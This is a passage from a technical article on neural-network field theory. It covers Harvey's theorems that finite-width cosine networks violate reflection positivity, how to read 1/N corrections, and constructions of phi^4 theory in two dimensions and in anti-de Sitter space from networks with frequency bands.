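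The Karhunen–Loève expansion turns this into a bound on the error. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\cdots$ are the eigenvalues of the two-point function, the total mean-square error of any $N$ fixed units is at least

$$\sum_{k>N}\lambda_k.$$

For the regulated $\phi^4$ theory on a circle, the bound is zero at 31 units, because the cutoff leaves only 31 waves. Replacing the fixed units with generalised functions like the Dirac delta doesn't help, because some average of the field is still the same in every draw.

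### One dimension: an exact kernel is not enough

Random frequencies remove this obstacle from the two-point function. With constant amplitude $\sqrt{2/N}$ and Cauchy frequencies of scale $m$, a cosine network has exactly the kernel $e^{-m|t|}$ at every width, even though each draw is smooth. This is the oscillator's two-point function up to a constant, so the network passes every test that uses only the two-point function. Harvey proved that the network's higher correlators still violate reflection positivity at every finite width.

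For quantities $A$ and $B$ built from the field at positive times, write $\langle A,B\rangle=\mathbb{E}[(\Theta A)B]$, where $\Theta$ reflects time. Reflection positivity requires $\langle A,A\rangle\ge0$ for every $A$. Now pick two times and let

$$v = \phi(t_1)-e^{m(t_2-t_1)}\phi(t_2).$$

With the kernel $e^{-m|t|}$, $\langle v,v\rangle$ is exactly zero. In the quantum theory, $\phi(t_1)$ and $\phi(t_2)$ create the same excited state with different sizes, and $v$ is the combination in which they cancel. If positivity holds, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies $\langle v,B\rangle = 0$ for every $B$.

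Take $B=\phi(t_1)^2\phi(T)$ with $T>t_2+2t_1$. In the exact four-point function, all the terms from Wick's rule cancel and one single-unit term remains:

$$\langle v,B\rangle = \frac{1}{2N}\left[e^{-m(T-3t_1)}-e^{-m(T-t_1-2t_2)}\right].$$

With $m=1$ and times 0.5, 1 and 2.5, this is $-0.316/N$. It is enough to break positivity. For a wide network, $\langle B,B\rangle$ is about 0.066, so the quantity $A=B+sv$ has

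$$\langle A,A\rangle \approx 0.066-\frac{0.632\,s}{N},$$

which is negative once $s$ exceeds about $N/10$. Widening the network makes the violation smaller but never removes it. Changing the output weights doesn't help either. For weights with kurtosis $k_a$, the mismatch $\langle v,B\rangle$ is $k_a$ times as large, and $k_a$ is at least 1.

Harvey's proof covers any target kernel that is a sum of finitely many decaying exponentials. It does not cover infinite sums, and it leaves open whether other architectures in one dimension fail in the same way.

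### When a 1/N term is physics and when it is an error

How much these theorems matter depends on what one claims about a network. Harvey distinguishes four claims by whether the theory is the finite ensemble or its infinite-width limit, and whether the goal is a quantum theory or an effective one. An effective theory needs to be accurate only at momenta well below its cutoff.

| Goal | The finite ensemble is the theory | The infinite-width limit is the theory |
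|---|---|---|
| Quantum theory | 1/N terms are interactions, but the theorems exclude this for standard architectures | 1/N terms are errors, and in two or more dimensions the field needs infinite variance at a point |
| Effective theory | 1/N terms are interactions, provided violations of positivity are much weaker at low momentum | 1/N terms are errors, and must be smaller than the error from the cutoff |

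The ReLU network's excess kurtosis is $15/N$ under all four claims, but its interpretation depends on what counts as the theory. The effective field theory of Halverson, Maiti and Stoner treats the finite ensemble as the theory, so changing the width changes the theory, and the kurtosis measures its interactions. Zhang's search for the least noisy network treats the infinite-width limit as the theory, and the kurtosis then measures how far the simulation is from that limit. Under this second interpretation, interactions have to come from something that survives the limit, such as dependence between the parameters.

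The theorems do not exclude a finite ensemble as an effective theory. They establish that positivity fails somewhere, but not at what scale, and a failure at momenta near the cutoff $\Lambda$ would be harmless. Harvey asks for interactions of order $1/N$ together with a violation of order

$$\frac{1}{N^\alpha}\left(\frac p\Lambda\right)^k, \qquad k>0,\ \alpha\ge0,$$

at momentum $p$, and considers this hard to achieve. The expansion in $1/N$ doesn't produce such a separation by itself, and it can't detect effects as small as $e^{-cN}$.

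The Cauchy cosine network supports this doubt. It has no cutoff, and its violation appears at times comparable to $1/m$, where one would want the theory to work. Harvey's construction produces a negative eigenvalue of only order $1/N^2$, so the network might still serve as an effective theory to first order in $1/N$. However, widening the network gives no range of momenta in which the violation disappears.

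The remaining option is to define an effective theory at infinite width and use the finite network only to approximate it, which Harvey considers the safest choice. A momentum cutoff also violates positivity, but only at distances below about $1/\Lambda$, where the theory is not meant to apply.

For a full quantum theory defined as a limit, one can compute averages of the field over regions with controlled errors. Operators such as $e^{\alpha\phi}$ at a single point are much harder, as in the Liouville simulation. Harvey concludes that, in a controlled computation, one can't distinguish the quantum theory from an effective one. The same is true of lattice simulations, which always have a finite spacing, so this weakness isn't specific to networks. But the lattice has the advantage that its spacing is a length one can shrink while holding the theory fixed, whereas changing a network's width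 doesn't change the resolution.

### Two escapes, and what the theorems leave alone

One can avoid Harvey's theorem and keep reflection positivity by giving up either finite variance at a point or exact rotation invariance. Fields with infinite variance at a point include Liouville theory and the $\phi^4$ theory below. The lattice lacks exact rotation invariance because it is symmetric only under the rotations that map the grid onto itself.

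A network can take that route too. Multiply $d$ independent Cauchy cosine networks, one for each coordinate. The kernel is

$$K(x,y) = \prod_{i=1}^de^{-m|x_i-y_i|},$$

which satisfies the two-point condition for a mirror perpendicular to any axis. The price is that directions are no longer equivalent. In two dimensions, the correlation at distance $1/m$ is 0.37 along an axis and 0.24 along a diagonal. At distance $5/m$, the values are 0.0067 and 0.0008, so the difference between directions gets worse with distance. On a lattice, the effect of the grid fades at distances much larger than the spacing. The product network has no separate parameter for reducing the asymmetry, because changing $m$ only rescales the whole pattern.

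The theorems also don't affect anything that doesn't need a quantum theory. Neal wanted a prior for functions, and a prior for images or medical records has no time coordinate to reflect. The Gaussian limit, Yaida's finite-width corrections and the results on how dependence builds up with depth all concern the statistics of real networks, and they remain correct whether or not reflection positivity holds.

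Ferko and Mutchler point out that physicists already study theories that lack one of the usual properties. Models of materials often lack the symmetry of special relativity, and open quantum systems, which exchange energy with their surroundings, don't conserve probability in the usual way. A finite network might be an interesting theory of this kind. As a next step, they suggest calculating how negative the quantity in the positivity condition can become at a given width. Their theorems don't cover fermions or other theories without ordinary probabilities, and theories without local degrees of freedom may be exceptions.

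### φ⁴ theory in two dimensions, built as a limit

*Constructive Neural Network Field Theory*, published in October 2026, takes the escape through infinite variance and proves that the limit exists. The paper treats $\phi^4$ theory in two dimensions with a Wick-ordered interaction,

$$V = \frac{\lambda}{4!}\int d^2x\,g(x):\phi(x)^4:,$$

where the smooth function $g\ge0$ is zero outside a bounded region. The network uses the frequency bands described earlier, with $N_j$ cosine units of momentum around $2^j$ in band $j$.

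Because the frequencies and phases stay fixed after one draw, the field without the interaction is exactly Gaussian at every width, and the $1/N$ interactions of ordinary cosine networks do not appear. But the kernel is slightly wrong and depends on the frequencies drawn. If $N_j$ is at least a certain constant times $(j+1)\,2^{4j}$, the error in band $j$ is at most $2^{-2j}$ throughout the region, for all but finitely many bands.

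There are two limits to take, more bands and more units per band, and the main theorems treat both orders:

| Order of the limits | After the first limit | After both limits |
|---|---|---|
| More bands, then more units | An interacting field with the kernel of the sampled frequencies | Standard φ⁴ theory |
| More units, then more bands | φ⁴ theory with a momentum cutoff | Standard φ⁴ theory |

Both results hold for almost every draw of the frequencies and phases, and for any $\lambda>0$.

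The proof adds one band at a time. With the lower bands fixed, the interaction multiplies the Gaussian density of the new band's output weights by an explicit factor. Only the term that Wick ordering subtracts can make the density less sharply peaked, and its effect is of order $\lambda j\,2^{-2j}$ relative to the Gaussian. Above some band, the density therefore has a single peak at least half as sharply curved as the Gaussian's, so the new weights fluctuate about as much as in the free theory. A larger $\lambda$ only raises the band at which this begins.

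The new band also changes the logarithm of the partition function by at most a constant times $j^3\,2^{-2j}$. This factor falls from 0.5 at $j=2$ to 0.001 at $j=10$, fast enough that the changes have a finite sum. The lower bands can produce a very large field, but too rarely to make the sum diverge.

The two limits can be taken in either order because the rate of convergence as bands are added doesn't depend on the number of units. To compare networks of different widths, the paper assigns each band one infinite list of frequencies and phases. A wider network uses more of the list and keeps the units already drawn.

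Mathematicians constructed this $\phi^4$ theory in the 1970s, so the paper's contribution is its method. The paper does not take the volume to infinity or check the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms. But the limit is the standard probability distribution for this theory, so one can use existing methods for both.

In $d>2$ dimensions, the effect of the interaction on the new band's weights scales as $\lambda\,2^{(d-4)j}$. It still fades in three dimensions, stays constant in four and grows in five or more. Even in three dimensions, Wick ordering no longer removes all the infinities, so one also has to adjust the mass as the cutoff rises.

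### Interacting fields in anti-de Sitter space

In November 2026, Ageev and colleagues moved the $\phi^4$ construction to anti-de Sitter space, a space of constant negative curvature. Its Euclidean version has points $(z,x)$ with $z>0$ and squared distances $(dz^2+dx^2)/z^2$, in units of the curvature radius. The boundary lies at $z=0$. In the AdS/CFT correspondence, a theory inside this space is equivalent to a conformal field theory on the $d$-dimensional boundary.

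Each unit is a cosine along the boundary multiplied by a function of $z$:

$$f(z,x) = B\,z^\Delta R(kz)\cos(p\cdot x+c).$$

Here $B$ is a constant, $R$ is a Bessel function scaled so that $R(0)=1$, and the exponent $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta(\Delta-d)=m^2$. The momenta $p$ and $k$ are drawn from a joint density proportional to $k^{2\Delta-d+1}/(p^2+k^2)$, with a cutoff. At every width, averaging over the phase and the momenta gives the propagator of a free scalar of mass $m$ in this space, exact up to the cutoff.

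As described earlier, the interaction changes only the density of the output weights. For one draw of the hidden parameters, the free field is Gaussian with the kernel

$$C(X,Y) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nf_i(X)f_i(Y),$$

so the interacting field is a $\phi^4$ theory with $C$ as its propagator. Another draw gives another $C$. The full ensemble is therefore a mixture of interacting theories that share a coupling but have different propagators. Its connected four-point function has a part from each source of non-Gaussianity. To first order in $\lambda$, with a Wick-ordered interaction,

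$$G_c^{(4)} = -\lambda\int dY\;\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{r=1}^4C(X_r,Y)\right]+\mathrm{Cov}(C_{12},C_{34})+\mathrm{Cov}(C_{13},C_{24})+\mathrm{Cov}(C_{14},C_{23}),$$

where $C_{12}=C(X_1,X_2)$. The integral is the intended interaction and survives at infinite width. The covariances measure how much the propagator varies between draws, and fall as $1/N$. In terms of the four claims, the limit is the theory here, and the covariances are errors.

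For a weighted average of the field with weights $J$, Ageev and colleagues calculate the width at which the two contributions to the fourth cumulant cancel:

$$N_{\rm cross} = \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(F^2)}{\lambda\int dY\,\left[(GJ)(Y)\right]^4}.$$

Here $F$ is the same weighted average of a single unit, $G$ is the exact propagator with its cutoff, and $(GJ)(Y)=\int dX\,G(Y,X)J(X)$. This generalises the single-input example in which the two effects cancelled at width 15. $N_{\rm cross}$ depends on $J$, so a network can be wide enough for one measurement and too narrow for another.

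The dense coupling between the output weights is hard to see in the weights themselves. To first order in $\lambda$, the joint fourth cumulant of weights $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$ is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{N^2}\int dY\,f_i(Y)f_j(Y)f_k(Y)f_l(Y).$$

At width 100, the prefactor is only $10^{-4}\lambda$, but $10^8$ combinations of indices contribute to the field.

Multiplying each unit of the same network by $z^{-\Delta}$ and taking $z$ to zero gives the boundary correlators. With the cutoff removed, the infinite-width limit gives the expected two-point function, proportional to $|x-y|^{-2\Delta}$, and the known first-order four-point function. The model contains no gravity because the space is a fixed background. Ageev and colleagues do not examine reflection positivity.

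They also show that these boundary correlators do not determine the field inside. For $\Delta>(d-1)/2$, the Bessel factor is an average of cosines $\cos(ukz)$ over a variable $u$. A second network can give each unit its own random $u$ instead of averaging over $u$ within the unit. The leading behavior near the boundary stays the same, because every cosine equals 1 at $z=0$. Further inside, the kernel contains the average of a product of cosines instead of the product of their averages. For example, when $\Delta=(d+1)/2$, $u$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and at $kz=\pi$ the average of $\cos^2(ukz)$ is ½, while the square of the average of $\cos(ukz)$ is zero. The two networks therefore have the same leading boundary two- and four-point functions, but their fields inside differ even at infinite width.
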